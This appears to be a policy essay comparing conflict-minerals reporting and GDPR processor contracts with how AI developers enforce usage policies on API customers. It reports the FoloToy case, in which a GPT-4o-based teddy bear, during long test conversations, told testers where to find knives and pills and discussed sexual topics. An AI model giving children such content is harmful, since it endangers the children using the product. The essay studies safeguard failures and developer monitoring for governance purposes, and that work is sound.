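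Customers can check that a report exists more easily than they can judge its quality. Industry representatives say some companies treat the filing as a bureaucratic exercise. Only seven of the 1,017 companies that filed in 2023 included an independent audit. The audit covers only the company's due diligence process and its description of that process, not the origin of the minerals. In GAO's 2022 sample, one company called its products conflict free without filing the audit that this claim requires.

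The law also required the Department of Commerce to assess the accuracy of these audits, with a first report due in January 2013. In 2016 Commerce officials admitted that they lacked the skills to do so. The department later reviewed some audits, but it has put off recommending improvements until the SEC revises the rule. It told GAO that, as of February 2026, it had taken no further action.

The rule may not last. In June 2026 the chair and vice chair of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) asked President Trump to end, revise or waive it, arguing that it drives American companies out of Central Africa and leaves the region's minerals to China. The President can end the requirements by certifying that armed groups no longer benefit from the trade. He can also have the SEC revise them or waive them for up to two years on national security grounds.

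### Smelters as a checkpoint

The DRC has an estimated 4,000 to 5,000 mines for these minerals, and thousands of manufacturers use the metal. Between the mines and the manufacturers, the ore passes through a limited number of smelters and refiners, which GAO calls a "choke point". If 1,000 companies each audited the 242 smelters and refineries in Apple's supply chain, they would carry out 242,000 audits, but they would need only 242 if they shared the results.

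The Responsible Minerals Initiative runs a shared smelter audit programme, the Responsible Minerals Assurance Process. Independent assessors examine a smelter's management and purchasing, and the programme publishes a list of the smelters that meet its standard. The phone company compares this list with the smelters its suppliers named on the template, and can press suppliers to stop using any that aren't on it. The questionnaire only has to trace minerals back to the smelter, because the auditor checks the smelter's own purchasing. GAO estimates that 79 percent of companies filing in 2023 used data from a smelter audit programme, and one company had removed every non-conforming smelter from its supply chain.

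But the programme may not tell the phone company which country its tantalum came from. Smelters regard their sources as commercial secrets, so some audit programmes publish only a risk category or one combined list of countries for all their smelters. A company that buys only from approved smelters may therefore still have to report that it couldn't determine where its minerals came from. For such companies, the 62 percent figure makes the system look worse than it is.

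A smelter audit also depends on accurate records. At many mines, workers bag ore with a numbered tag that is supposed to stay with it until it reaches the smelter. Smelters rely mostly on such records, which people can forge, and they mix ore from several sources. In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness reported that the most widely used tagging scheme had allowed ore from unapproved mines, including some occupied by armed groups, to be tagged as if it came from approved ones. An auditor at the smelter could easily miss this because the tags would appear to be in order.

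Some smelters have also withdrawn from audit programmes, arguing that the SEC rule doesn't apply to many of their direct customers. Company representatives told GAO that only the largest companies have the purchasing power to insist that smelters take part, and that removing a smelter several tiers away is slow. Alternative suppliers can be hard to find.

### Effects in eastern Congo

Better filings were meant to reduce armed groups' income and, through that, violence. GAO used data from 2004 to 2022 to compare the parts of eastern DRC that the law was likely to affect most with parts it was likely to affect less. After accounting for factors such as mineral prices, rainfall and earlier violence, GAO found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence.

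After the law, the average affected territory with small-scale gold mines was 43 to 95 percent more likely than before to have at least one violent event in a given month. Gold is easier to smuggle than the other three minerals and harder to trace once melted. Most of the DRC's gold goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia, which the rule doesn't cover. Armed groups that found tin or tantalum less profitable may therefore have started fighting over gold.

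Several academic studies that GAO reviewed reached similar conclusions. Jeffrey Bloem found in 2023 that the law had roughly doubled the probability of conflict in the DRC through 2016. The number of workers at tin, tantalum and tungsten mines had fallen by 42 to 51 percent, and Bloem suggests that miners who lost their income had more reason to join armed groups. Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim found more looting of civilians in the first years after the law, perhaps because armed groups were replacing lost mining revenue. Bok Baik and colleagues found that after companies began filing in 2014, conflict became less likely in territories with an average number of tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, and more likely in those with an average number of gold mines.

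The American law's effects are hard to separate from those of a mining ban that the DRC's president imposed in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011, shortly after Congress passed the law. Some of the harm may be due to the ban, which GAO used to help identify the affected territories. The SEC objected to parts of GAO's method, and GAO made adjustments that didn't materially change its findings.

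Defenders of the rule can point to better monitoring. In a 2017 cable, the State Department credited tracing schemes with reforms that reduced armed groups' presence around tin, tantalum and tungsten mines. In a 2020 study, households in areas with such schemes reported less interference from undisciplined soldiers but didn't feel safer. In a later survey of mines, armed groups, army units or criminal networks interfered at 35 percent of small-scale sites for these three metals, compared with 55 percent of gold sites. This gap is consistent with tracing having helped where it could be done, though part of it may have existed before the law.

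Even perfect tracing would have left armed groups with other sources of money. M23, one of the largest, earned an average of $27,000 a month by taxing people who carried goods through a single border crossing. Experts told GAO they wouldn't expect the rule alone to reduce violence much. The rule seems to have improved companies' knowledge of their suppliers and pushed some of the violence towards the mineral they could trace least well.

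### Could model developers play the smelters' role?

Like smelters, foundation model developers are few, and a great many firms depend on what they produce, but checks on developers would be less effective. Smelters are in the middle of the chain, so their auditors can look back at purchases that have already happened. Developers are at the start, before most of the harm that usage policies try to prevent, which happens when deployers use the model. An auditor at Anthropic's offices couldn't find out whether the hospital in the earlier example reviews its discharge instructions, especially if Anthropic itself can't read what customers do with Claude through a cloud service.

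The comparison works better for facts that start with the developer, such as a model's test results and known flaws. One audit could check these facts for every deployer, and a standard form could carry them through the software company to the hospital. The form would have to ask about the particular product, because if the software company uses five models and lists the flaws of all five, the hospital's list will include flaws irrelevant to its product, just as the phone company's list includes irrelevant smelters.

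The parties' leverage also differs. Phone companies can put pressure on smelters by refusing their metal, and hospitals could similarly agree to buy only software built on audited models. That would help enforce the developer's duties to its customers, but it would do little to enforce the customers' duties to the developer, because enforcing those depends on the developer's willingness to cut off a paying customer.

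If only some developers enforce strict rules, deployers who want to break those rules can switch to a model without them, much as armed groups seem to have shifted to gold, which was harder to trace. Checks on the strict developers would then show good results while the harm continued elsewhere.

A safety clause can be drafted so that, unlike the SEC rule, it does not accept "could not determine" as an answer. A clause that requires the software company to make reasonable inquiries about human review at the hospital would let the company give that answer. Requiring a dated record of each review, and treating a missing record as a breach, would prevent this, although someone would still have to check that the records were genuine.

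## GDPR contracts between controllers and processors

The GDPR sets most of the terms of contracts between controllers and processors, requires each firm to bind the next one in the chain, and lets regulators fine firms at every level. A company that files under the conflict minerals rule can report that it asked its suppliers and couldn't find out where its minerals came from, but a controller can't meet its GDPR duties with a similar answer.

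The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016 as *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*. Britain kept its own version, the UK GDPR, after leaving the EU. Under both, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. If the hospital in the earlier example were in Europe, it would be the controller of its patients' records. The software company would be its processor, and AWS, whose servers run the model, would normally be a sub-processor.

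### What Article 28 puts in the contract

Article 28 applies before anyone signs. A controller may use only processors that offer "sufficient guarantees" of appropriate technical and organisational measures to protect the data. A certificate or an approved code of conduct can help to show this. The two sides then need a written contract that describes the data, the purpose of the processing and how long it will last. In it, the processor must promise to:

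- process the data only on the controller's documented instructions, unless EU or national law requires something else
- bind its staff to confidentiality
- take the security measures that the GDPR requires
- follow the rules on sub-processors
- help the controller respond when people exercise their rights over their data
- help the controller with security, breach reports and risk assessments
- delete or return the data when the service ends
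- give the controller the information it needs to demonstrate compliance, and allow audits and inspections.

The last promise goes further than the right to ask questions in Anthropic's Bedrock terms.

A processor that wants to use a sub-processor needs the controller's written permission. If the controller has given general permission, the processor must announce each change in advance so that the controller can object. The processor must also impose "the same data protection obligations" on the sub-processor by contract. Because the law requires this pass-through clause, a processor that drops it breaks the law as well as its contract, which should make each link in the chain more reliable.

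If the sub-processor fails in its duties, the first processor remains "fully liable" to the controller. If data leaked at AWS, the hospital could therefore claim against the software company, with which it has a contract. This gives the software company a reason to choose its suppliers carefully. But a small company may be unable to pay for a large leak, and it probably has no more influence over AWS than the hospital does.

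### Duties that exist without the contract

Processors also owe duties directly under the GDPR, regardless of their contracts. They must secure the data, keep records of their processing, cooperate with the regulator and tell the controller about a data breach without undue delay. The controller then normally has 72 hours to notify the regulator. A processor that starts deciding for itself what the data are used for becomes a controller for that use, with a controller's duties.

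The GDPR fills several gaps in private contracts. A data protection authority can fine both controllers and processors without being a party to their contract. Unlike the workers who sued Wal-Mart, people whose data a firm mishandles have a right to compensation that doesn't depend on a contract. A processor that hides a data breach also risks a greater penalty, because hiding it is a second violation.

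### What the controller has to know about the chain

*Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024) says that a controller's responsibility reaches to the end of the processing chain. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where Europe's national authorities agree on how to interpret the GDPR, issued the opinion in response to a 2024 question on this point from Denmark's data protection authority.

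The controller should always have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor, even if the risk is low. The first processor should supply these details without being asked and keep them up to date. The controller may need them to respond to a breach several tiers down, or to tell a patient which firms have received her data. It also has to be able to reach the next firm in the chain if one in the middle goes bankrupt or stops answering. The phone companies in the previous section had no comparable legal right to answers from their suppliers.

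The controller must also check that every firm in the chain offers sufficient guarantees. It can start from the information its processor provides, but it should ask for more if this looks incomplete or wrong, and verify more of it when the processing is high-risk. It can use questionnaires, certificates, outside audit reports or its own inspections.

A controller doesn't have to collect every contract between processors and sub-processors. According to the EDPB, it should request a copy when it has reason for doubt, for example after a breach, and should check a sample of contracts as part of its audits. Sampling can work well. If four of a hospital's 40 sub-processors have contracts without the required terms, and the hospital reads eight of the 40 contracts at random, it has about a 61 percent chance of finding at least one of the four.

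Reading a contract shows only whether it passes on the duty. The EDPB points out that clauses alone can't demonstrate that a firm has put its guarantees into practice.

### Customers who cannot negotiate

The Danish authority's questions drew on a review that found that many controllers did much less than this. Twenty-two authorities contacted around 100 public bodies in 2022, in fields such as health, tax and education, about their use of cloud services. The EDPB's *2022 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2023) reports the results.

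Of the 98 bodies the report counts, 87 used cloud providers or planned to by the end of the year. Only 32 of the 87 had carried out a data protection impact assessment, the risk assessment the GDPR requires for high-risk processing. Thirty-six monitored technical and organisational measures to ensure compliance. Some bodies had no Article 28 contract even though the provider was already processing their data.

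In most of the cases investigated, the public bodies said they had found it hard to negotiate their own terms. The providers offered standard contracts, which the bodies could accept or refuse. The right to object to a new sub-processor was often just as limited. Several providers announced changes in a newsletter or on a website, and a customer that objected could often only terminate the contract. If a new sub-processor created a risk that a hospital valued at €50,000, but moving to another provider would cost €2 million, the hospital would accept the sub-processor, and the provider would know that.

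Public bodies mostly didn't use their right to audit providers, and relied instead on a yearly look at certification reports and documents on the provider's website. Some said that providers don't allow audits, or that they couldn't get an outside auditor to examine the points that worried them. Many also didn't know precisely what diagnostic data providers collect about how people use a service. In most cases, someone asked the provider for details only because the authorities were investigating.

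In the EDPB's view, a controller that freely accepts a provider's terms and uses the service accepts full responsibility for compliance, even if its bargaining position is weak. The hospital is therefore legally in charge of a provider that may refuse to negotiate its contract.

The public bodies may have exaggerated their weakness, since a body with a poor contract has a reason to blame the provider. The authorities also chose which bodies to contact, so the figures may not represent the whole public sector. The EDPB noted that some public buyers had negotiated tailored contracts, and thought others should make more use of those results and act together before claiming they had no power. Its chair at the time, Andrea Jelinek, was more sympathetic in the press release, *Coordinated Enforcement Action, use of cloud-based services by the public sector* (2023), acknowledging that public bodies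 struggle to obtain compliant services.

British evidence supports the case for buying together. The Competition and Markets Authority's (CMA) cloud market investigation found that the top 1 percent of customers account for over half of cloud revenues. According to the CMA's *Appendix K Public sector procurement*, individual public sector organisations are among the largest customers of most of the providers it contacted. A provider has much more to lose from offending one of these organisations than from losing a school. But the UK public sector could lose its ability to negotiate favourable terms within a decade, according to an analysis described in IT Brew's *Cloud lock-in could entrench AWS and Azure across UK government, report warns* (2024).

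### How the European Commission got new terms from Microsoft

Even the European Commission, which leads the purchase of Microsoft products for all EU institutions, signed contracts that broke data protection rules. EU institutions have their own data protection law, Regulation 2018/1725, whose provisions on processors closely match the GDPR's. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) enforces it.

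The EDPS first examined the institutions' 2018 contract with Microsoft and recommended changes in March 2020. The next contract, signed in May 2021, defined Microsoft's duties as a processor more clearly and added detailed audit rights. Five days after the signing, the EDPS opened a new investigation because it had indications that the institutions hadn't dealt with several of its most serious concerns.

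In the decision that followed, the EDPS (2024) found that the Commission had not adequately specified which data Microsoft could collect for which purposes, and had not worked out which data would go to which recipients in which countries. This was partly a failure of the information condition. The law required Microsoft to act only on the Commission's instructions, but the Commission couldn't give clear instructions about data flows it hadn't mapped.

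The EDPS reprimanded the Commission and gave it until 9 December 2024 to correct the contract and its practices. From that date, the Commission also had to stop its use of Microsoft 365 from sending data to Microsoft, its affiliates and its sub-processors in countries without an "adequacy decision", the EU's formal recognition that a country protects personal data well enough. The Commission and Microsoft challenged the decision in court, according to Digital Watch's *EU reviews Microsoft 365 data compliance*, and they also changed the contract.

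| Issue | What the EDPS found in 2024 | What changed by July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | The contract didn't clearly match types of data to purposes | The Commission specified both and gave Microsoft and its sub-processors binding instructions |
| Transfers abroad | The contract didn't make clear which data could go to whom, where and why | Transfers may go only to countries listed in the contract, for specified recipients and purposes |
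| Government requests for data held in Europe | The contract didn't ensure that only EU or national law could stop Microsoft from telling the Commission | Only EU or national law can do so |

The supervisor, Wiewiórowski (2025), concluded in *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission's use of Microsoft 365* that the Commission was now in control of its use of the service. The Commission had taken measures to keep the purposes of data processing clear if Microsoft changed how its services work, which is useful because Microsoft updates the software constantly. Some of the improvement came from engineering and staffing. Microsoft had finished a project to keep customers' data within Europe, with some exceptions, and was locating more staff and data centres there.

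The Commission's size probably helped it get these terms, but it had been just as large in 2018 and 2021. Pressure from the regulator had increased since then. The EDPS sent the Commission and Microsoft its preliminary findings in January 2023 and held a hearing that October. Microsoft and the Commission signed a first amendment in December. The order of March 2024 then set a date after which the Commission could not lawfully continue some of the data flows. Although the order was addressed only to the Commission, it meant Microsoft could no longer count on keeping this customer on the old terms. Microsoft also cared about its reputation, and had told the EDPS that findings based on outdated facts would "needlessly harm the reputation and business of Microsoft".

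Other EU institutions that buy Microsoft 365 under the same contract can now use the improved terms without repeating the negotiation, according to the EDPS's *European Commission brings use of Microsoft 365 into compliance with data protection* (2025). The EDPS still wants them to make their own assessments. A hospital outside the contract doesn't automatically get these terms.

The investigation took more than four years, but the EDPS examined only certain provisions of the law and based its conclusion on documents that the Commission submitted. PPC Land's *Microsoft gets EU hall pass despite admitting it can't protect European data* criticised the closure because, a month earlier, a Microsoft France director testifying under oath had been unable to guarantee that the company would never pass French data to US authorities without French authorisation. A contract can require Microsoft to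 notify its customer of a request for data, but the company remains bound by American law.

### Fines on processors

The EDPS directed its order at the customer, but Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has also punished suppliers. In March 2025 it fined Advanced Computer Software Group, a National Health Service software provider, £3,076,320. This was its first fine on a processor under the UK GDPR, according to Clifford Chance's *ICO fines processor after inadequate security measures lead to widespread disruption* (2025).

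In August 2022 hackers entered the systems of Advanced's health and care subsidiary through a customer account without multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. They took data on 79,404 people, including instructions for getting into the homes of 890 people receiving care there. The company had installed multi-factor authentication on many systems but not all. The ICO's *Software provider fined £3m following 2022 ransomware attack* (2025) also lists poor vulnerability scanning and slow or incomplete software updates among the company's failings. The ICO had first proposed a fine of £6.09 million.

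In October 2025 the ICO fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million over a 2023 cyberattack (ICO, 2025). It fined the parent company £8 million as a controller and its pensions subsidiary £6 million as a processor. A security alert went off within ten minutes, but Capita took 58 hours to isolate the infected device, against a target of one hour. Capita had too few staff monitoring alerts and had not fixed a weakness in its administrator accounts despite at least three warnings.

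The hackers took data on about 5.7 million people from the pensions subsidiary, according to the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025). The subsidiary's £6 million fine works out at about £1 per person, compared with £39 for Advanced. The ICO had proposed £20 million, but reduced it after hearing the company's arguments and reaching a settlement. Suppose a processor with similar security has a 5 percent chance each year of an attack that leads to a fine. A £20 million fine would then cost it £1 million a year on average, and a £6 million fine £300,000. That £300,000 could easily be less than the cost of hiring enough security staff, though the company would also risk losing clients.

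In a comparable case in April 2022, the French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Dedalus Biologie €1.5 million over both its security and its contracts. The company sells software to medical laboratories, and medical data on nearly 500,000 people had leaked. While moving two laboratories to different software, it had extracted more data than they had asked for. Its contracts also lacked terms that Article 28 requires, which the CNIL counted as a violation by the processor. Processors therefore share responsibility with their customers for including the required terms.

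All of these fines came after data breaches. According to the ICO, Capita's defences against intruders moving through its network were weak from May 2018 to March 2023. More than 600 organisations used the pensions subsidiary, and Article 28 entitled each of them to an audit right, but any checks they made did not get the weakness fixed during those years.

A client has little reason to pay for an audit that mostly benefits others unless clients share the cost, as manufacturers do with smelter audits. Cloud customers similarly rely on shared certification reports, but they have little say in what the auditor examines.

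### Where the model developer fits

The GDPR's duties attach to the processing of personal data, so they may not cover the company that trained the model. If Anthropic can't see customers' content on Bedrock, it probably isn't a processor of the discharge notes that a hospital handles there, in which case Article 28 gives the hospital no right to audit it. The hospital would have stronger legal protection against a leak of a patient's data than against a flaw in the model that causes the patient to get the wrong dose.

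Lawmakers could write a similar rule for model safety, and the EU AI Act already requires written agreements between some AI suppliers and their customers. A regulator can check fairly easily whether an account had multi-factor authentication, but "sufficient guarantees" that a model won't confuse two units of measurement would need an agreed test, and the developer would have to share the results.

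A safety version of Article 28(4) would also make the software company liable to the hospital for the developer's failures. That would help the hospital, which could claim against a firm it has a contract with. The software company would have to recover its loss from a developer that supplies its model "as is", on terms a small customer probably cannot change.

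## Usage policies for models sold through an API

The developer's usage policy is one of the terms that a small customer can't change. The developer has the most control over whether customers follow the policy when it sells access through an API, which lets a customer's software send text to the developer's servers and receive the model's answer. Because the model stays on those servers, the developer can cut off a customer's access at any time.

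### How the policy reaches a customer's users

A company that builds on OpenAI's models first accepts a services agreement. The May 2025 version makes the customer responsible for everything that happens under its account, including what people do through the customer's application. The customer also promises not to break OpenAI's policies or permit its end users to break them. The agreement refers to these policies without reproducing them, so OpenAI can change the rules for its customers by publishing a new version of the policies. The latest version took effect on 20 November 2026, a month after OpenAI announced it. Anthropic's latest policy took effect on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026).

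A customer that promises not to permit something can choose how to prevent it. It can put the rules in its own terms, filter what its users type, or close the accounts of people who misuse the product. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) set a stricter rule, much closer to a true pass-through clause, for a feature that creates synthetic voices from a written description. A customer that uses this feature must disclose that the speech is AI-generated and must require its end users to follow the same rules.

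The developer has weaker contractual rights against end users than against its customers. xAI, which makes the Grok models, states in its customer terms that supplying a customer creates no direct contract with that customer's end users. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is written to apply to anyone who submits inputs to Claude, including the end users of other companies' products. But many of those end users, like the hospital, have made Anthropic no promise, so Anthropic would have to act through its customer. Under OpenAI's agreement, OpenAI may ask the customer to suspend an end user's account, and may suspend it directly if the customer doesn't act promptly.

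### Bans and conditions

Both policies ban some uses outright, such as developing weapons, sexually exploiting children and committing fraud. They allow other uses if the customer takes precautions, and these conditions matter more to an ordinary business like the hospital's supplier.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid customers from automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas such as medicine, credit, housing and employment. The previous version, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), referred only to high-stakes "decisions". The new text adds transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person. This matters for AI agents, which can take such a step without making the decision, for example by filing eviction papers after a landlord has decided to evict a tenant. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the change as a clarification.

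The 2025 version of the rule on professional advice banned giving tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. The 2026 version bans "building or offering AI tools" that give other people such advice, so it applies more clearly to the application builder. The builder also may not suggest that the AI holds a licence.

Anthropic's conditions are more detailed. When a customer uses Claude to make a recommendation about an individual in one of eleven listed areas, a qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must review it before anyone acts on it or gives it to that individual as advice. The customer must also tell the individual that AI was involved. Some decisions that are wholly in the individual's favour, such as paying an insurance claim, don't need the review. *Usage policy update*, an earlier Anthropic announcement, presented these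 requirements as rules for consumer-facing uses, but the current policy applies them to anyone who uses Claude to make such a recommendation.

It is unclear whether these rules cover the discharge software in the hospital example. Anthropic's medical category includes recommending or adjusting a medication's dose, but it excludes software that helps people understand advice from a qualified person, as long as the software doesn't add a new recommendation. The supplier could reasonably argue that its product only restates what the doctor decided. If the model then prints 50 milligrams where the doctor wrote 5, it has arguably made a new recommendation, but by then the supplier has decided that it didn't need a reviewer. OpenAI's rule looks more likely to require a review, since sending a patient home with instructions affects the patient's safety. OpenAI's service terms also include a warning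 that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

OpenAI and Anthropic both have separate rules for children. OpenAI forbids exposing minors to graphic sexual or violent content, encouraging them to diet in unhealthy ways, or promoting dangerous challenges to them. Under its services agreement, customers need a parent's or guardian's consent before they let a minor use the service. Anthropic requires products that serve minors to follow additional guidelines. It also requires any public-facing chatbot to disclose that it is an AI, either at the start of each session or in the product's interface.

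### From reviewing applications to monitoring accounts

OpenAI used to review applications before they launched, and the changelog in its usage policies shows how it stopped. Its 2021 guidelines listed uses it would almost always approve and uses it disallowed, and ruled out tools for generating tweets and Instagram posts. In October 2022 OpenAI stopped making developers who followed its policies wait for approval after submitting an application. Two weeks later it stopped requiring developers to register applications at all, and announced that it would look for violations with "a combination of automated and manual methods".

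Review before launch gives the developer a description of the product, including who will use it and for what. It is also expensive. If 100,000 companies applied each year and each review took two hours, the developer would need about 125 full-time reviewers, assuming each works 1,600 hours a year. The review would also cover only the customer's plan, and the customer could change the product the day after approval by rewriting its instructions to the model.

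A developer can monitor what customers actually do with its model for as long as they use it. It can check the prompts that reach its servers and the outputs that leave them. It can also look for patterns in an account, such as a sudden rise in traffic or many prompts that its filters block. OpenAI's services agreement allows the company to use customers' content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse.

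The number of conversations makes a usage policy difficult to enforce. Suppose one in 10,000 conversations breaks the policy, and an automated filter catches 90 percent of these but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. Out of a million conversations, the filter would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag about 10,000. Fewer than one in a hundred flags would be a real violation, so the developer couldn't sensibly suspend a customer over a single flag. It could look for accounts with unusually many flags and have staff read some of their conversations.

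End-user identifiers can make patterns in flagged conversations clearer. An end-user identifier is a code, such as a scrambled account number, that the customer's software attaches to each request to show which of its users sent it. The developer doesn't need to know the user's name. Suppose 10,000 households own a talking toy, and all the conversations go through the toymaker's single account. If 200 conversations are flagged and 190 carry the same identifier, one household is probably trying to provoke the toy, and the developer can ask the toymaker to block that household. If the 200 flags come from 180 households, the toy itself is probably at fault. Without identifiers, the developer would see 200 flags from one account in both cases.

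But the developer may not know the context. An explanation of a sexual practice may be acceptable in an application for adults and a serious violation in a toy. A customer's standing instructions to the model may reveal the audience, for example by telling the model to act as a teddy bear, but the customer can leave this information out. A request for discharge instructions does not show whether a nurse will read the result before the patient does. Human review is therefore one of the most important conditions in both policies and one of the hardest to monitor through an API.

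Some customers also arrange for zero data retention, so the developer doesn't keep their prompts and outputs after processing them. A filter can still check each message as it passes through, but staff can't go back and read a suspicious conversation, and patterns that take weeks to appear are harder to find. Hospitals and other customers with confidential material have good reasons to want this, but they are also the customers for whom a mistake can do the most harm.

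### The FoloToy case

In November 2025, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, found a serious violation in a toy built on one of OpenAI's models. The group had bought four AI toys and could fully test three. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes its researchers' conversations with the toys. One was FoloToy's Kumma, a $99 teddy bear that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o unless the owner chose another model.

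Running on GPT-4o, Kumma told the testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags in a house. In some longer conversations, of ten minutes to an hour, it explained sexual fetishes in detail and introduced sexual topics that the testers hadn't mentioned. When they switched the bear to a model from the French company Mistral, it also gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match.

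The results show that FoloToy's safeguards could fail badly, but not how often an ordinary child would hear something harmful. The testers had raised the subject of sex themselves and thought a child was unlikely to ask the same questions, and the toys gave different answers to the same question at different times. A rocket-shaped toy from another company, Curio, refused most questions about dangerous objects and kept to its limits in longer conversations. The rocket may have used an OpenAI model too, since Curio's privacy policy lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data. If so, the difference came largely from the safeguards each toymaker added.

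When PIRG asked OpenAI for comment on toys that use its models, OpenAI pointed to its usage policies and said it gave companies tools for detecting harmful content and monitored its services for violations. The policy in force at the time banned exposing minors to sexual content.

PIRG published its findings on 13 November. The next day it announced that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025). Futurism reported that FoloToy had at first promised to withdraw only Kumma, but then suspended sales of all its products and announced a safety audit.

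The bear was back on sale on 24 November, ten days after the announcement. FoloToy described its audit as a full week of review and testing, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*. Owners could now select either of two versions of GPT-5.1, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for the bear. Neither company had confirmed that OpenAI had restored access, though the article's headline presents the new options as proof that it had. In January 2026, OpenAI told Mashable that it had not reversed the suspension (*ChatGPT in children's toys*, 2026).

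OpenAI didn't explain how its models could still appear in the menu. The options may not have worked, or FoloToy may have reached the models through another company's service. Since November 2026, services have needed OpenAI's approval to give others direct access to its models. According to AFP, FoloToy also stated on its website that Kumma now used another supplier, the chatbot platform Coze, which is owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

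The bear did better when PIRG's R.J. Cross tested it again in December, deflecting the earlier questions about sex and matches. Cross called this "kind of the bare minimum". FoloToy's chief executive told Mashable that the company had tightened its content rules and narrowed the range of topics the bear would discuss. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* notes that OpenAI didn't disclose the terms of the suspension. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI asked for any of these changes.

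### Who caught the breach and who punished it

In this case PIRG did the monitoring. It could buy the toy and talk to it for an hour, but it couldn't cut off access to the model, as OpenAI could. OpenAI's own monitoring should also have had a chance to catch the problem, because the GPT-4o conversations ran through its API, but OpenAI acted publicly only after PIRG published the results.

One case can't show how well OpenAI's monitoring works in general. OpenAI may suspend many customers without announcing it, and the public is more likely to hear about violations that outsiders find. FoloToy's bear may also have had too few users to stand out. But the company sold it as a toy, and anyone who looked at its website could have worked out that children would use the bear. A reviewer would have learned this from a one-page application before launch.

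The suspension may have been a weaker punishment than it looked. Suppose a toymaker earns $5,000 a day in profit and can return to the market with another AI model after ten days. Losing access to its first model then costs it $50,000. If proper safeguards would cost $20,000, the toymaker saves money on average by skipping them unless the chance of punishment is above 40 percent. Bad publicity would raise the loss, and it probably worried FoloToy more than losing one supplier did. But OpenAI didn't control the publicity, which came from PIRG and the press.

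The developer can also undermine its threat of suspension, intentionally or not, by continuing to supply a customer through another route. If FoloToy did keep using GPT-5.1 after the suspension, it lost almost nothing from the suspension itself.

### Questions at sign-up

PIRG later tested how easily a toymaker could get access to a model. Futurism reported that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions" and wanted little more than an email address and a credit card number. Anthropic asked how the testers planned to use its models and whether their product was for minors.

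The testers then used three developers' platforms to build chatbots that imitated an AI teddy bear, each in less than 15 minutes. Anthropic's platform was one of the three, according to NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*. Anthropic's question didn't stop the testers, but that isn't necessarily a failure, because Anthropic allows products for minors under its additional guidelines and the testers weren't selling anything. The answer is useful only if the developer acts on it, such as by monitoring the account more strictly or asking for test results before the product goes on sale.

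Colleen Chien, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Mashable that a developer could go further by running a programme for vetted partners, who would have to complete training or certification before receiving access. Chien pointed out that if a developer only suspends customers after a violation, "the damage has already been done".

OpenAI does work with some customers in advance, and told Mashable that its "managed customers" discuss safety and deployment with its sales team. This probably favors the customers who spend the most, so a small toymaker with a risky product could easily be missed. A developer could instead choose which customers to review by risk. If 2 percent of the 100,000 companies in the earlier example were building products for children or patients, reviewing only those would take 4,000 hours a year, which is the work of two to three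 reviewers. Companies might lie about their products to avoid review, but their marketing would often expose the lie, and the developer would then have a simple reason to suspend them.

### The case for leaving enforcement to developers

Developers can reasonably argue that no regulator could have acted as quickly as OpenAI did. PIRG announced the suspension one day after publishing its report. Britain's data protection regulator took more than two and a half years after the 2022 attack on the software provider Advanced to fine the company. A regulator has to gather evidence and hear the company's side before imposing a penalty. OpenAI's agreement lets it suspend a customer for breaking its policies, without notice if necessary, and the customer can appeal afterwards.

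A suspension can also reach products that people have already bought. When a developer blocks a toymaker's account, every toy that depends on the model loses access at once, whereas many families would miss or ignore a recall over a dangerous battery. A suspension is also easier to enforce across borders. FoloToy is based in Singapore and shipped Kumma from China, so an American regulator might have had trouble making it comply, but OpenAI only had to stop serving the account. OpenAI told Fox Business that the same rules apply to every developer that uses its API (*Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*).

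These advantages begin only when somebody notices the violation. If a bear has been on sale for six months, a one-day response shortens the children's exposure very little. The speed also depends on the developer's willingness to act. FoloToy was a small customer in the middle of a scandal, which made it easy to suspend. Suspending a hospital group that pays millions of dollars a year would be harder, because the developer would lose the revenue and patients might depend on the software.

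Developers also argue that customers are better placed to make their products safe. OpenAI told Mashable that the companies that license its models are solely responsible for their products' outputs, and its agreement requires those companies to cover OpenAI's losses from some claims. The toymaker chooses the instructions, the safeguards and the age group, but it can't retrain GPT-4o, which is the source of some of the weaknesses. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, which is where Kumma failed worst. A toymaker that knew this could have ended each conversation after a few minutes or made the bear forget earlier messages. Miko 3, a robot that PIRG also tested, remembered little or nothing from one question to the next, which limited how far a conversation could escalate.

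### What outsiders can find out

Groups like PIRG can help with monitoring only if they can learn which products use which models. OpenAI's services agreement makes this harder, because neither OpenAI nor the customer may make public statements about their relationship without the other's written permission. Mashable reported that OpenAI does let customers name a specific model if they use its developer platform, so it is unclear what customers may disclose. Cross argued that secrecy keeps researchers from connecting similar failures in different toys. If five toys that use the same model fail in the same way, the model is a likely cause, but a researcher who doesn't know they share a model would see the failures as unrelated.

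OpenAI's policy also bans "unsolicited safety testing". OpenAI evidently didn't enforce this ban against PIRG, and it may be aimed at people who attack OpenAI's systems directly. A cautious researcher could still worry that it covers a long conversation designed to make a toy misbehave. An explicit exception for testing products on sale to the public would remove the doubt, with little downside for OpenAI.

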